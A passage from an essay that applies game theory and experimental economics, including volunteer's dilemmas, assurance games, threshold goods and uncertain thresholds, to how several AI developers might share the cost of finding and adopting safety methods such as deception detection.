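| 9 | 0.16 | 0.24 | 0.21 | 0.09 |
| 12 | 0.12 | 0.20 | 0.22 | 0.07 |

If each person volunteers slightly more often than they should, the chance that nobody volunteers falls much more in a group of 12 than in a small group. The fitted chance of failure hardly changes between two and six people. There are only a handful of leading AI developers, so they are in the range where a larger group doesn't help much.

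Kopányi-Peuker (2018), in *Yes, I'll do it*, ran a larger experiment with payoffs much closer to the example. The 648 participants, in groups of 3, 15, 39 or about 100, each decided once whether to volunteer. Everyone in a group received 10 euros if at least one member volunteered, and each volunteer paid either 5 or 8 euros.

In groups of three, 31% of people volunteered at the lower cost and 20% at the higher cost, compared with theoretical predictions of about 29% and 11%. At least one person volunteered in 67% of these groups at the lower cost and 41% at the higher cost. In the larger groups, between 11% and 23% of people volunteered, with no steady decline as groups grew, and every group of 15 or more had a volunteer. There was only one group of 39 and one of about 100 at each cost, so their success is weak evidence by itself, but with around a fifth of members volunteering, it was very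 unlikely that any of these groups would have no volunteer.

However, the large groups also paid many times over for something they needed once. If 21% of 103 people volunteer, about 22 of them pay. This is cheap when the cost is 5 euros, but a duplicated research programme could be very expensive. (Duplication might also have some value in research, if a second team catches the first team's mistakes, but the game leaves this out.)

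*Revisiting the volunteer's dilemma* (Guha, 2020) offers another explanation for the success of large groups. In its model, people dislike not knowing the odds they face. Small groups may become less likely to succeed as they grow, but larger groups always succeed because some members always volunteer while others never do. This split also fits the experiments of Goeree and colleagues, who found large differences between individuals.

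Kopányi-Peuker also summarises two experiments on the waiting version. Amnon Rapoport and a colleague found that people in groups of nine volunteered earlier than theory predicts. Linda Babcock and colleagues gave groups of three people two minutes in which any one of them could make an investment that would benefit them all. About 84% of the groups succeeded, but in roughly two thirds of those groups, nobody invested until the last moments. Waiting that long can work when investing takes one click, but it is too late to begin a two-year research programme.

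These results suggest that people volunteer more than theory predicts, but not that small groups can be relied on to produce a volunteer. Of the groups of three with the higher cost, 59% got nothing. Companies have far more at stake than the participants did and can talk to each other, which should make them better at coordinating. They can also calculate better, so they could be better at waiting for another company to do the work.

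### When size or cost settles who pays

Differences between developers sometimes remove the problem. The clearest case is when only one developer would gain by paying for everything. Suppose the research costs 6, and the result is worth 10 to a large developer but only 5 to each of four smaller ones. None of the smaller developers will pay 6 for something worth 5, and the large developer knows this, so it pays. This is the only equilibrium. The large developer also can't bluff very convincingly about refusing to pay, because nobody else would fund the research.

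Unequal values alone don't determine which developer will fund the research. If the result were worth 20 to the large developer and 10 to each of the others, any of them would still gain by funding it alone, and for each developer there would still be an equilibrium in which it is the only funder. The large developer would lose more if nobody funded the research, so it might stop waiting for the others and fund it first, but the smaller ones can't be certain of that.

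Size more easily determines who supplies the good when the amount can vary, as with the large developer that funded all seven units of continuous research. Hovi reaches the same result for a military alliance between one large country and two others half its size. Similarly, a large developer might need a more reliable deception detector than a small one would ever build, so it couldn't wait for the small developer to solve its problem.

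A lower cost does not settle which developer will produce the result. Suppose the result is worth 10 to each of two developers, A and B. A can produce it for 3 because it already has the right team, while B would have to pay 6. It makes sense for A to do it, but B doing it while A free-rides is also an equilibrium. There is a third equilibrium in which both randomize, which requires each to be indifferent between producing the result and holding back. A is indifferent if B holds back with probability 0.3, and B is indifferent if A holds back with probability 0.6. A therefore volunteers 40% of the time and B 70% of the time, even though B's cost is twice as high.

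I doubt that many real companies would behave like that. In an experiment by Healy and Pate, which Kopányi-Peuker describes, people in groups of two or six volunteered less when it cost them more. But the player with the lowest cost doesn't always volunteer. Diekmann had conjectured that players are more likely to settle on the equilibrium in which the low-cost player volunteers when it is "risk dominant", which roughly means that it is the safer one to play when a player is unsure what the others will do. Kawagoe, Matsubae and colleagues tested this in *Asymmetric Volunteer's Dilemma Game* and found that it doesn't necessarily hold.

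The waiting version is more useful. A developer with a low cost saves less by holding out, so it should supply the result earlier than one with a high cost. Each developer needs to know only its own cost. There may still be a delay, because A has to wait long enough to find out whether B's cost is even lower.

### One responsible developer and one careless one

Whether one developer is enough also came up in an online debate about whether the world would be safer with one advanced AI project or several. Supporters of several projects argued that a single responsible developer could transform the situation. It might find an alignment method that keeps working as models become more capable and share it with everyone, or produce convincing experimental evidence that standard training makes models seek power, which would lead other developers to check for this much more carefully. Having several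 developers raises the chance that one of them will succeed.

A critic replied that having several developers also makes it more likely that one will build a dangerous system. In the critic's view, destroying is easier than protecting, so one company's aligned system might do little good if a careless rival builds a misaligned one three months later.

Both sides use the same arithmetic. Suppose, with more invented numbers, that each of five developers has an independent 20% chance of finding the method. The chance that at least one finds it is then 67%. But if each also has a 5% chance of causing a disaster, the chance of at least one disaster is 23%. The most important factor is how far the method reduces the risk at the other four developers. If it cut the risk at every developer from 5% to 1%, the chance of at least one disaster would fall to about 5%, roughly the same as for one developer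 without the method. If only the developer that found the method used it, the chance would still be about 19%.

The critic accepted much of this. If a developer found and shared a scalable method, the critic thought there was about a 75% chance that it would meaningfully change the risk of catastrophe. But the critic mainly doubted that the developer would share it, since that would give valuable trade secrets to competitors. Supporters answered that a developer with an aligned system could do a lot of good without sharing the method. It could use the system to gather evidence about whether other models are safe, or win customers by proving that its own model is safe. The critic guessed that fewer than 500 people could check such a proof. That objection seems weaker, because customers already rely on experts and regulators to check things they can't check themselves.

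One supporter concluded that a good developer's influence will probably outweigh a careless one's for the next few years, but that this could easily reverse once AI systems can design world-ending weapons. The critic disagreed even about the next few years.

The supporters are mostly talking about finding the method, which is close to best-shot, while the critic is talking about using it, which is closer to weakest-link. But even for finding the method, the supporters leave open who will pay for the research, since each developer can hope that another will.

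## When several developers must contribute

A single volunteer isn't enough when the research costs more than any one developer can spend, or when it needs something that each developer holds separately. For instance, to study whether deception looks the same inside every company's models, each company must examine its own. In the invented example, this case is the result that comes in two halves. Each half costs 6 and is worth nothing without the other, but the two together are worth 10 to each developer.

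| | B contributes | B doesn't contribute |
|---|---|---|
| **A contributes** | 4, 4 | −6, 0 |
| **A doesn't contribute** | 0, −6 | 0, 0 |

This is the Assurance game, which has one equilibrium where both developers contribute and another where neither does. Both developers prefer the first, so each has a reason not to contribute only if it doubts that the other will.

### How sure a developer has to be

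Let p be the probability, in A's opinion, that B will contribute.

- Contributing gives A an average of 4p − 6(1 − p), which is 10p − 6.
- Staying out gives A 0.

A therefore does at least as well by contributing if p is at least 0.6, which is the cost of 6 divided by the value of 10. If the research cost less or were more valuable, A would need less confidence to contribute.

If the research comes in five parts and all five developers must pay 6, a developer gets its 4 only when all four of the others contribute. The chance of that still has to be at least 0.6. If the others decide independently and each contributes with probability r, then r⁴ must be at least 0.6, which requires r to be at least 0.88. If a developer gives each of the others an 80% chance of contributing, the chance that all four contribute is only 41%, and the developer would lose 1.9 on average by contributing.

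The same 0.88 appeared in the Volunteer's Dilemma, as the chance that each of five developers held back. The formula is the same because in both games a developer's contribution changes the outcome in only one situation. In the Volunteer's Dilemma, that is when all the others hold back, and here it is when they all contribute.

The 0.88 figure depends on the others deciding independently. If all four responded to the same news in the same way, they might all contribute or all stay out, and a 60% chance for each could be enough.

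### Why the worse equilibrium can win

A developer with no idea what the other will do might treat both choices as equally likely. It would then lose 1 on average by contributing, so it would not contribute. In a symmetric two-player game like this one, an equilibrium is risk dominant if each player's choice is the best response to a 50% chance of either choice by the other. Here the risk-dominant equilibrium is for neither developer to contribute, although both would be better off if both contributed.

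Myatt and Wallace (2005), in *Production Targets and Free Disposal in the Private Provision of Public Goods*, give a simple test. Contributing is risk dominant for two players only if the good is worth at least twice as much to each of them as each has to pay. The example fails this test because the good is worth 10 to each player, less than the required 12. For a larger group, the analogous condition is that the good's value to one member must cover the total cost to everyone. With five developers, the total cost could be at most 10, or 2 each, even though the result is worth 50 to them together. Projects that cost between 10 and 50 would therefore fail the test despite being worth doing.

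Myatt and Wallace cite two lines of theory that favour the risk-dominant outcome in two-player games. In the first, rational players aren't certain which game they are in, and this doubt is enough to make them choose the safer option. In the second, players respond to what others did recently and sometimes make mistakes, and in the long run they spend almost all their time in the risk-dominant equilibrium. A few AI companies whose leaders know one another are a poor match for the second theory, and perhaps for the first. The two-developer case is also close, since A needs to raise its estimate only from 0.5 to 0.6.

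A threshold can be useful even though it creates this problem. Myatt and Wallace give the example of a committee that needs a quorum to make decisions. The quorum wastes the efforts of those who attend when too few others do, but it gives each member a reason to attend. Take the five equal developers from the continuous case, who each value research at 4 ln(1 + X) and together fund only 3 of the 19 units that would be best for them as a group. If they could bind themselves to discard anything short of 19 units, contributing 3.8 each would become an equilibrium, but so would contributing nothing. Myatt and Wallace find that a lower target works better, set at about the most that one player would be willing to fund alone. Here that is about 9 units, three times what the developers would fund without a threshold.

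However, a threat by developers to throw away 8 units of useful safety research is hard to believe. The economist Bengt Holmström made this objection to such schemes in general and concluded that they need an outside party to carry out the threat.

### What changes the trust threshold

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, use the same reasoning for a wider choice. Their companies decide whether to develop AI responsibly, which means keeping up an acceptable level of spending on safety, security and social impact. A company cooperates if doing so has the higher expected value given its beliefs about the other company. In the letters used earlier, that condition is

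pR + (1 − p)S > pT + (1 − p)P.

In an Assurance game where R > T and P > S, it becomes

p > (P − S) / [(P − S) + (R − T)].

With the example's payoffs, the right-hand side is 6/(6 + 4), or 0.6 again. Askell and colleagues call such a figure a minimum trust threshold. In a Prisoner's Dilemma no value of p is high enough, because a developer does better by staying out even if it is certain the other will contribute. In Chicken, more trust makes things worse, because a developer that expects the other to do the research has less reason to do it itself. Askell and colleagues mention this exception in their footnotes.

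They list five factors that make cooperation more likely. One, High Trust, is a higher value of p. The other four change the payoffs, and each lowers the threshold. The table shows the effect of changing one payoff at a time in the invented example.

| Factor | Change | Chance needed |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 0.60 |
| Shared Upside | The result is worth 12 to each developer, so R = 6 | 0.50 |
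| Low Exposure | A developer that contributes alone still gets tools worth 3, so S = −3 | 0.43 |
| Low Advantage | A developer that lets its partner down loses 2 through damage to its reputation, so T = −2 | 0.50 |
| Shared Downside | If neither contributes, new regulation costs each of them 3, so P = −3 | 0.43 |

Low Exposure is probably the easiest of these to arrange for research. A developer could begin with the parts that have some use even if its partner drops out, or do its half in stages and check its partner's progress as it goes.

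Trust and payoffs also affect each other. If A learns that B has more to gain from cooperating, A should expect B to cooperate, which makes cooperating more attractive to A. The process can also run in reverse, so Askell and colleagues see value in some forgiveness, which stops a single mistake or misunderstanding from starting a cycle of distrust. They also expect one-shot games to understate the chance of cooperation, because companies deal with each other repeatedly and the threat of retaliation can make a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma more like an Assurance game.

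They think an Assurance game is easier to solve than a Prisoner's Dilemma, because any change to the payoffs or probabilities that solves a Prisoner's Dilemma would also solve an Assurance game, but not vice versa. In an Assurance game, showing B that A has hired a team for its half of the research could be enough to get B to contribute, whereas in a Prisoner's Dilemma B would just learn that it can free-ride.

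Real cooperation is also less clear-cut than it is in the table. Askell and colleagues acknowledge that companies can cooperate to different degrees or unintentionally fail to do their part, and that it may be unclear whether a company has kept an agreement. For example, if a developer assigns three junior researchers to its half of the work, it and its partner could reasonably disagree about whether it has contributed.

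Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, applies a similar argument to the plans that leading developers publish for dangerous capabilities. These plans describe what would trigger stricter safeguards, but they don't let other companies see how a developer would decide what to do in a crisis. In Mengesha's view, this uncertainty lowers each company's expectation that the others will act, so all of them invest too little. (Uncertainty about where the threshold lies can have a similar effect, but here everyone knows how much research they need.)

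### When three of five are enough

Many joint projects need several developers but not all of them. Suppose that any three of the five can complete the result if each pays 3, that extra contributors add nothing, and that nobody gets a refund if the project fails. *Participation and the Provision of Discrete Public Goods* (Palfrey and Rosenthal, 1984) introduced games of this kind. A developer's best choice depends on how many of the other four contribute.

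| Others contributing | Payoff from contributing | Payoff from staying out |
|---|---|---|
| 0 or 1 | −3 | 0 |
| 2 | 7 | 0 |
| 3 or 4 | 7 | 10 |

Nobody contributing is an equilibrium, because a developer contributing alone would lose 3 and gain nothing. Exactly three contributing is also an equilibrium. If one of the three dropped out, it would save 3 but lose 10, and a fourth contributor would give up 3 for a result it would get anyway. There are ten ways to choose three developers out of five, so there are ten equilibria of this type. No other fixed number of contributors is stable. A single contributor would withdraw. With two, either contributor would do better by withdrawing, and any other developer would do better by joining. With four or five, any contributor could save 3 by leaving without affecting the result.

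The developers therefore have to solve two problems in the same game. They need to be confident that enough others will contribute, which is an Assurance problem, and they have to settle which two of them will benefit without contributing, which is a game of Chicken.

Both problems arise if the developers choose independently and each contributes with the same probability p. One developer's contribution decides the outcome only if exactly two of the other four contribute, which has probability 6p²(1 − p)². Paying 3 for a result worth 10 makes sense only if that probability is at least 0.3, which requires p to be between about 0.34 and 0.66. A developer stays out below that range because it expects the project to fail, and above it because it expects the project to succeed without its help.

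At the two ends of the range, a developer is indifferent between contributing and not contributing, so both are equilibria in which everyone randomizes. The lower one is unstable. If p rises slightly above 0.34, contributing becomes the better choice and p keeps rising. If p falls slightly, it keeps falling until nobody contributes. The upper one is stable but much worse than an agreement. The five developers reach the threshold 78% of the time and get a total of about 29 on average, compared with 41 under an agreement that names three contributors.

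Nöldeke and Peña (2020), in *Group size and collective action in a binary contribution game*, study what happens to the best equilibrium of this type as the group grows while the threshold stays the same. They prove that both the chance of success and the average payoff fall. These are the figures for the example:

| Developers | Chance that each contributes | Chance that the project succeeds | Average payoff |
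|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 7.0 |
| 4 | 0.87 | 0.91 | 6.5 |
| 5 | 0.66 | 0.78 | 5.9 |

With three developers, each knows that the project needs them. When there are more, each can hope that enough others will contribute for them to stay out. In the Volunteer's Dilemma, adding developers made failure more likely but left the average payoff at 4. Here, it also lowers the average payoff. With 12 or more developers who face the same costs, the only equilibrium in which all of them behave alike is one where none contributes.

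Philosophers have disagreed about which game best describes such goods. In *Free-Rider Problems in the Production of Collective Goods* (1987), Jean Hampton objected to the habit of treating every free-rider problem as a Prisoner's Dilemma. According to Sollars (2003), Hampton thought that a good produced in a single step leads to a Battle of the Sexes, a game usually illustrated by a couple who want to spend the evening together but disagree about where to go. On this view, the five developers all want some group of three to do the research and disagree only about which three. Hampton concluded that people should find it easier to reach a good outcome in this game than in a Prisoner's Dilemma or Chicken.

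Sollars replies that Hampton gives no condition that clearly separates these cases from Chicken, so the claim that free-riding is less tempting doesn't hold as it stands. One possible test is whether a contributor would welcome another. It would in a game of Chicken where contributors share the burden, but in a Battle of the Sexes an extra contribution would make things worse. In the example, a fourth contributor makes no difference to the first three, so the case falls between the two games. Each of the three would still much rather be one of the two developers that contribute nothing, and that preference is enough to make them hold out.

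Agreeing on who will contribute seems to work very well among small groups in experiments. Van de Kragt, Orbell and Dawes (1983), in *The Minimal Contributing Set as a Solution to Public Goods Problems*, let people choose whether to give a fixed amount of money toward a good that the group received only if a specified number of them gave. Groups that couldn't communicate fell short 35% of the time. Slightly over half of those that succeeded had more contributors than necessary, so fewer than a third of these groups had exactly the right number.

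Groups that could talk worked out how many contributors they needed and chose who they would be. These groups always produced the good, with almost no waste. Van de Kragt and colleagues suggest that this works because each person chosen knows that their own contribution is critical and that the others chosen are in the same position. Naming the contributors deals with both of the developers' problems, since it settles who contributes and gives each contributor a reason to expect the others to contribute.

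Van de Kragt and colleagues point out that contributing still isn't always a member's best choice, since one unreasonable member can ruin the plan. They expect this to become a bigger problem as groups grow. With five developers, group size is less of a worry than the length of the commitment. The participants had to follow through on a small payment, while a developer would have to keep a team on the project for years, through changes of leadership and budget cuts.

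The good's value also matters. Experimenters measure it with the step return, the good's total value to the group divided by the cost of reaching the threshold. In games with low, medium and high step returns, people contributed more when the return was higher. The step return is about 1.7 in the two-developer Assurance game (20/12) and about 5.6 when any three of five developers can do the work (50/9), so the experiments suggest the second project has a better chance.

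However, the step return doesn't reflect how many others a developer has to rely on. It is also 1.7 (50/30) when all five developers must pay 6, even though each must then be 88% sure of each of the other four instead of 60% sure of one. A good return doesn't guarantee success either. In experiments on threshold goods, groups typically reach the threshold only 40 to 60% of the time.

### Using a method after someone has found it

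Finding a way to detect deception is close to a best-shot good, so a single developer can find a method and share it. Using the method is closer to a weakest-link good, so the other developers must use it too.

The alignment tax is what a developer gives up, in money, time or performance, by using such a method to make a system aligned instead of building the same system without it. Askell and colleagues don't use the term, but they describe several examples in their discussion of responsible development. A company may have to collect better data, test its systems for longer, or accept worse performance, as when it limits a self-driving car's speed for safety. It may also lose revenue from products it decides not to build. They add that the company might never recover these losses through higher sales or fewer lawsuits.

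Suppose that avoiding a disaster is worth 10 to each of five developers, and that they avoid it only if all of them use the method. This is the Assurance game with the alignment tax in place of the research cost. If the tax is 6, a developer has to think each of the others is at least 88% likely to adopt the method before adopting it too. If further research reduces the tax to 2, the threshold falls to 67%. If the method improves the product enough to offset the tax, a developer will adopt it whatever the others do. Research that reduces the tax on a known method can therefore be valuable even if it produces no new findings about alignment.

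Developers can also use a method more or less thoroughly. Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* models people who each decide how much effort to put into keeping a shared system working. If only the largest effort counts, the person with the highest benefit-cost ratio does all the work. If only the smallest effort counts, each person matches the others up to the level they would want for themselves. This allows many equilibria, since everyone making the same low effort is also stable. The best equilibrium is the level wanted by the person with the lowest benefit-cost ratio.

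Suppose that each of the five developers values the lowest level of care any of them takes, m, at 4 ln(1 + m). A unit of care costs four of them 1 and the fifth 2, perhaps because the method fits its models badly. The four would each choose 3 units if the fifth did too, but the fifth stops at 1 because more care would be worth less to it than it costs. Extra care by the others would not raise the lowest level, so they also stop at 1. The best level for the group is about 2.3. Moving there would leave the fifth developer about 0.6 worse off and each of the others about 0.7 better off, so the others could compensate it.

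In Varian's weakest-link model, the number of developers matters only if their costs differ, because with identical costs the best equilibrium is also the best outcome for the group, whatever its size. When costs differ, a larger group is more likely to include a developer with a very high cost, which lowers reliability for everyone. A new AI company with little safety expertise could have this effect even if it does nothing to hinder the others' efforts.

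Even identical players can fail to reach the best equilibrium. Van Huyck, Battalio and Beil tested this in *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure* (1990). In groups of 14 to 16, each person repeatedly picked a number from 1 to 7. They earned more when the lowest number in the group was higher, and less when their own number was higher. Everyone earned $1.30 if they all picked 7 and $0.70 if they all picked 1, but a person who picked 7 while somebody else picked 1 got only $0.10. Very few people began with 1, yet the lowest number soon fell to 1 in every group, and most people eventually picked 1 too. When the same two people played together repeatedly, most pairs settled on 7.

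The trust threshold helps explain the difference. A person choosing between 7 and 1 gains 60 cents if everyone else picks 7 and loses 60 cents if somebody picks 1, so they need at least a 50% chance that everyone else picks 7. In a pair, they need to be 50% sure of one person, but in a group of 15 they need to be about 95% sure of each of the other 14. With five developers, each would need to be about 84% sure of each of the others, which is still a lot to ask of competitors.

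Seeing what others do makes this much easier. Varian shows that when one of two players chooses first and the other sees the choice, only the best equilibrium remains, because the first player knows the second will match it, up to the level the second wants. This may partly explain why Harrison and Hirshleifer, whose participants also moved in sequence, found so little free-riding under the minimum rule. A developer that adopts a method early and lets outsiders verify it can therefore encourage others to follow. When contributions are added together, the first player can instead leave the second to contribute, so moving early and visibly is much more useful for adoption than for many kinds of research.

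A developer might also make its own safeguards depend on its rivals'. Mengesha reports that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, included a condition under which it could lower its required safeguards if another developer passed a capability threshold without them. This follows the logic of a weakest-link good, since one company's safeguards protect the world less if another has already gone ahead without them. Mengesha objects that the condition relaxes a commitment without reducing the harm. It would do more good if the prospect of Anthropic lowering its safeguards persuaded the other developer to keep its own.

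Whether the use of safety methods is a weakest-link good depends on the danger. An attacker who wants a model's help can choose the one with the weakest safeguards, so the laxest developer largely determines the risk of misuse. With accidents, each developer that adopts a method reduces the overall risk, even if others don't adopt it. In the earlier invented figures, where the method cuts each developer's chance of causing a disaster from 5% to 1%, each adoption lowers the chance of at least one disaster by between 3.3 and 3.8 percentage points, depending on how many other developers already use the method.

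The benefits of adoption then nearly add up, as they do with continuous research. If every developer would lose 100 in a disaster, using the method is worth at most 3.8 to the developer that adopts it, but more than 16 to all five together. They all adopt it if the alignment tax is 3, but at a tax of 6 they are in a Prisoner's Dilemma, and none of them adopts it even if each is certain that the others will. Building trust between developers could therefore do a lot to prevent misuse, but much less to prevent accidents unless the tax also falls.

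## When nobody knows how much research is enough

In an Assurance game, the developers have to know the threshold. Suppose they know that 10 units of research, at a cost of 1 each, will produce the result worth 10 to each of the five developers. If each pays for 2 units, nobody wants to drop out, because a developer that dropped out would save 2 and lose 10.

Now suppose the threshold is equally likely to lie anywhere from 0 to 20 units. The average is still 10, but each unit adds only 0.05 to the chance of success. That is worth 0.5 to the developer that pays for it and 2.5 to all five together. Since a unit costs 1, nobody pays, and the developers again face a Prisoner's Dilemma. They would do best to fund all 20 units at 4 each, which would guarantee success and leave each of them with 6. But a developer that dropped out of this plan would save 4 and lose only 2 in expected benefit, because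 the chance of success would fall from 100% to 80%.

The research still either works or doesn't, but each additional unit makes success a little more likely, so the developers' problem can be treated as funding a continuous good. Barbieri and Malueg (2014), in *Private Information in the BBV Model of Public Goods*, explain that the discrete model becomes the continuous one if the probability of success is read as the amount of the good. They take the idea from Nitzan and Romano (1990), in *Private provision of a discrete public good with uncertain cost*, whose example is a firm fighting a court case that will set a precedent for others. No fixed sum wins the case, but spending more makes winning more likely.

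### What one more unit is worth

Let v be the value of success to one developer, n the number of developers and f(X) the probability density of the threshold at the current total X. This density is roughly the chance that the next unit will be the one that completes the result. One more unit is then worth

- v × f(X) to the developer that pays for it
- n × v × f(X) to all the developers together.

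As with other continuous goods, a cost between these two values creates a Prisoner's Dilemma. When the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere in a range, its probability density is 1 divided by the range's width. With v = 10 and a cost of 1, a developer will therefore pay only if the range is at most 10 units wide.

| Threshold lies between | Value of a unit to its payer | Value to all five | Units funded in the best equilibrium |
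|---|---|---|---|
| 8 and 12 | 2.5 | 12.5 | 12 |
| 6 and 14 | 1.25 | 6.25 | 14 |
| 4 and 16 | 0.83 | 4.2 | 0 |
| 0 and 20 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 0 |

A little uncertainty makes the developers pay for more than the 10 units they expect to need, as insurance. Slightly more uncertainty makes them stop altogether. (In the first two rows, nobody paying is also an equilibrium, as in any Assurance game.)

These ranges are unusually favourable because they end abruptly, which gives the developers a definite total to aim for. *Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes* (Barrett, 2013) finds that coordination normally collapses without such an end point. Suppose instead that the threshold is most likely to be 10 units and that the probability density falls in a straight line to zero at 5 and 15. The developers stop at 12.5 units, where the next unit is worth exactly what it costs the developer who pays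 for it, and accept a one in eight chance of failure. The group would do better to continue to 14.5 units, where the chance of failure is one in 200. Nitzan and Romano prove that with enough uncertainty every equilibrium supplies too little of the good, and that for some distributions even a tiny amount is enough.

### When uncertainty raises contributions

*Discrete public goods under threshold uncertainty* (McBride, 2006) shows that more uncertainty about the threshold can increase contributions if the good is valuable enough. In the model, each player contributes either a fixed amount or nothing, and contributes if the chance that doing so makes the difference between failure and success is at least the cost of contributing divided by the value of the good.

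In the earlier project, any three of five developers could complete the result by paying 3 each, and a developer would contribute only if it had at least a 0.3 chance of being pivotal. If the threshold is equally likely to be two, three or four contributors, the fourth contributor has a one in three chance of being pivotal, so four developers contribute instead of three. If the threshold is equally likely to be any number from one to five, each contributor's chance falls to 0.2, so nobody contributes.

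But if the result were worth 20 to each developer, a chance of 0.15 would be enough, and all five would contribute in the second case. Each would contribute even if it expected no one else to, since a lone contributor would have a 0.2 chance of success. Wide uncertainty about how much research is needed can therefore keep the fear of contributing in vain from deterring developers, if the result is valuable enough.

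McBride tested the theory on students in groups of five. Each student had one token to keep or spend. According to McBride's working paper (2004), *Discrete Public Goods under Threshold Uncertainty*, the results supported the predictions only moderately. Students contributed more when they thought they were more likely to be pivotal, but they didn't follow the theory's exact rule.

### Barrett and Dannenberg's experiments

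*Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2012) reports the best-known test of an unknown threshold. For the test, 400 students at the University of Magdeburg played a game in groups of ten. Each student could buy up to 10 poker chips at €0.10 each and another 10 at €1 each for a common pool. Every chip in the pool paid each member of the group €0.05. If the pool fell short of the threshold, each member lost €15. Each student also had €20 that they couldn't spend on chips, so that nobody would lose their own money.

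The players first proposed a group target and pledged individual contributions, neither of which was binding. They then chose how much to contribute. The threshold was 150 chips in some groups, while in others a computerised spinning wheel set it between 100 and 200 after everyone had contributed.

Eight of the ten groups with a known threshold and a fixed loss reached the threshold. In each of the two that failed, one person gave far less than they had pledged. None of the ten groups with an unknown threshold and a fixed loss avoided the loss, and only one contributed enough to have any chance of avoiding it, a 7% chance.

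The rule for one more unit explains the difference. The cheap chips could supply at most 100, so a group had to buy expensive ones to go beyond that. An expensive chip costs its buyer €0.95 after the €0.05 return. When the threshold can be anywhere in a range of 100 chips, one more chip reduces the chance of losing €15 by one percentage point, which is worth €0.15. When the range is 10 chips, one more chip reduces that chance by ten percentage points, which is worth €1.50. The buyer breaks even when the range is 15/0.95, or about 15.8 chips.

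*On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2014) tested this dividing line by adding three narrower ranges, again with ten groups of ten for each. The first and last rows of the table are the 2012 results.

| Threshold (chips) | Groups certain to avoid the loss | Average group contribution | Players who kept their pledge |
|---|---|---|---|
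| 150 | 8 of 10 | 150.9 | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | 4 of 10 | 153.5 | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | 0 of 10 | 117.4 | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | 0 of 10 | 112.9 | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | 0 of 10 | 77.2 | 18% |

The other six groups in the second row still had a 20% to 70% chance of avoiding the loss. In the third row, where the range is only 10 chips wider, the best group contributed 139, one short of the lowest possible threshold. Contributions didn't fall to zero, the level theory predicts, but many people bought only the cheap chips.

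When the range was narrow, players mostly used pledges to tell the others what they would do, but when it was wide, they used them to get the others to contribute more. If nobody knows how much safety research is enough, developers' public commitments to it might deserve the suspicion that they are meant to get other developers to contribute more.

### From students to companies

The instructions never mentioned climate change, so the students' views on it didn't affect the results. The dividing line depends on the size of the loss and the cost of a chip, not on the number of players, so it would be the same with only five developers. *Collapse, social tipping dynamics, and framing climate change* applies the same reasoning to a few large actors. If avoiding a climate threshold requires large emitters such as China and the United States to cut emissions, each has a reason to cut its own when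 it is confident that enough others will, but uncertainty about the threshold can remove that reason.

The near-total failure is less likely to carry over to companies. The students were anonymous and played for real only once, whereas companies can watch each other for years and respond. In *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025) had groups of six play ten rounds, seeing everyone's contributions after each one. With a known threshold of $120, 90% of the groups avoided disaster. When the threshold could be anywhere from $0 to $240, the average chance of avoiding it was still 42%. Repetition may have helped. But this range also started at zero, so every dollar reduced the risk, whereas the first 100 chips from Barrett and Dannenberg's groups did not reduce it.

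The students also all knew the range and the odds, an advantage that developers lack. The experiments are good evidence that an unknown threshold makes cooperation harder, but a research director can't learn from them how much uncertainty is too much.

### Uncertainty about the harm

Not knowing how bad a disaster would be has a much smaller effect. Suppose that 10 units are enough, but success is equally likely to be worth 5 or 15 to each developer. A developer that drops out still saves 2 and loses 10 on average, so it remains an equilibrium for each to contribute 2.

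Barrett and Dannenberg also tested uncertainty about the size of the loss. When groups knew the threshold was 150 chips but the loss could be anywhere from €10 to €20, all ten avoided the loss. When the threshold was uncertain too, none did. Across the 2012 experiment, 18 of 20 groups avoided the loss with a known threshold, compared with 0 of 20 with an unknown one.

Even the smallest possible loss was bigger than the €6 that an equal share of the chips cost, but developers might disagree about whether there is a serious danger at all. A developer that values success at only 1 won't contribute 2 towards it, even if it knows the threshold exactly.

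A developer can also have reason to fund research despite an unknown threshold if the expected harm is large enough. When the threshold could be anywhere from 0 to 20, a developer that values success at more than 20 gains from every unit it funds, whatever the others do. The economist Martin Weitzman argued that the expected loss from climate change could be unlimited, and Barrett points out that each country would then want to do everything it could, even if it acted alone. A company might not behave like this even if it believed the danger was enormous, because it can't lose more than it has, and most of the harm would fall on other people.

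### Disagreement about how hard alignment is

Developers disagree about how much alignment research is likely to be enough. One might expect modest improvements to current methods to work, while another might think the problem needs new ideas. This disagreement can stop a project even if every developer is certain of its own view.

Suppose 10 units are enough, and the five developers plan to fund 2 each. One of them is sure that 6 units would do. It expects the other four to provide 8, so it thinks its own share is unnecessary and drops out. Another is sure that the threshold is 20. It would have to add 12 units to the others' 8 for a result worth only 10 to it, so it drops out too. The remaining three provide 6 units and get nothing. They could still reach 10 by funding about 3.3 each, but only if they find out in time that the other two have dropped out.

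### Recognising success

The students also found out at the end whether they had reached the threshold, but a developer might not. If a model passes every test for deception, its developer may have solved the problem, or the tests may miss the kind of deception that matters.

In the example, later research is worth more when developers can tell whether earlier research succeeded. Suppose again that the threshold is between 0 and 20, and that 10 units have clearly not been enough. The threshold must then lie between 10 and 20, so the next unit has a 0.1 chance of completing the result and is worth 1 to the developer that funds it. After 15 units without success, the next is worth 2. If someone had funded the first 10 units, the developers would therefore have good reason to finish the work. If nobody can tell whether those 10 units worked, the next one is still worth only 0.5.

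This depends on the developers knowing that 20 units are enough. Without that limit, a long run of failures could instead convince them that the problem is much harder than they thought.

Deciding when to stop is also a coordination problem. Suppose the developers agree to share the cost until alignment is solved. Each can save money by declaring success early, which leaves any developer that isn't convinced to continue with fewer partners. A developer that expects the others to leave may stop too, so all five could stop even though most of them privately doubt that the method works. They could reduce this risk by agreeing in advance on what evidence would count as success, ideally with someone outside the companies to judge it. But it may be hard to specify a test that a deceptive model couldn't pass before the research is done.

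### Would better measurement help?

If a study revealed the exact threshold, the safety result would become a lumpy good again. The developers would be playing Chicken if the threshold were below 10 units, and an Assurance game if it were between 10 and 50.

With a starting range of 0 to 20, each developer would gain 8 on average from such a study, assuming they then coordinated and shared the cost equally. Any one of them might therefore pay for the study alone, though it would rather someone else did.

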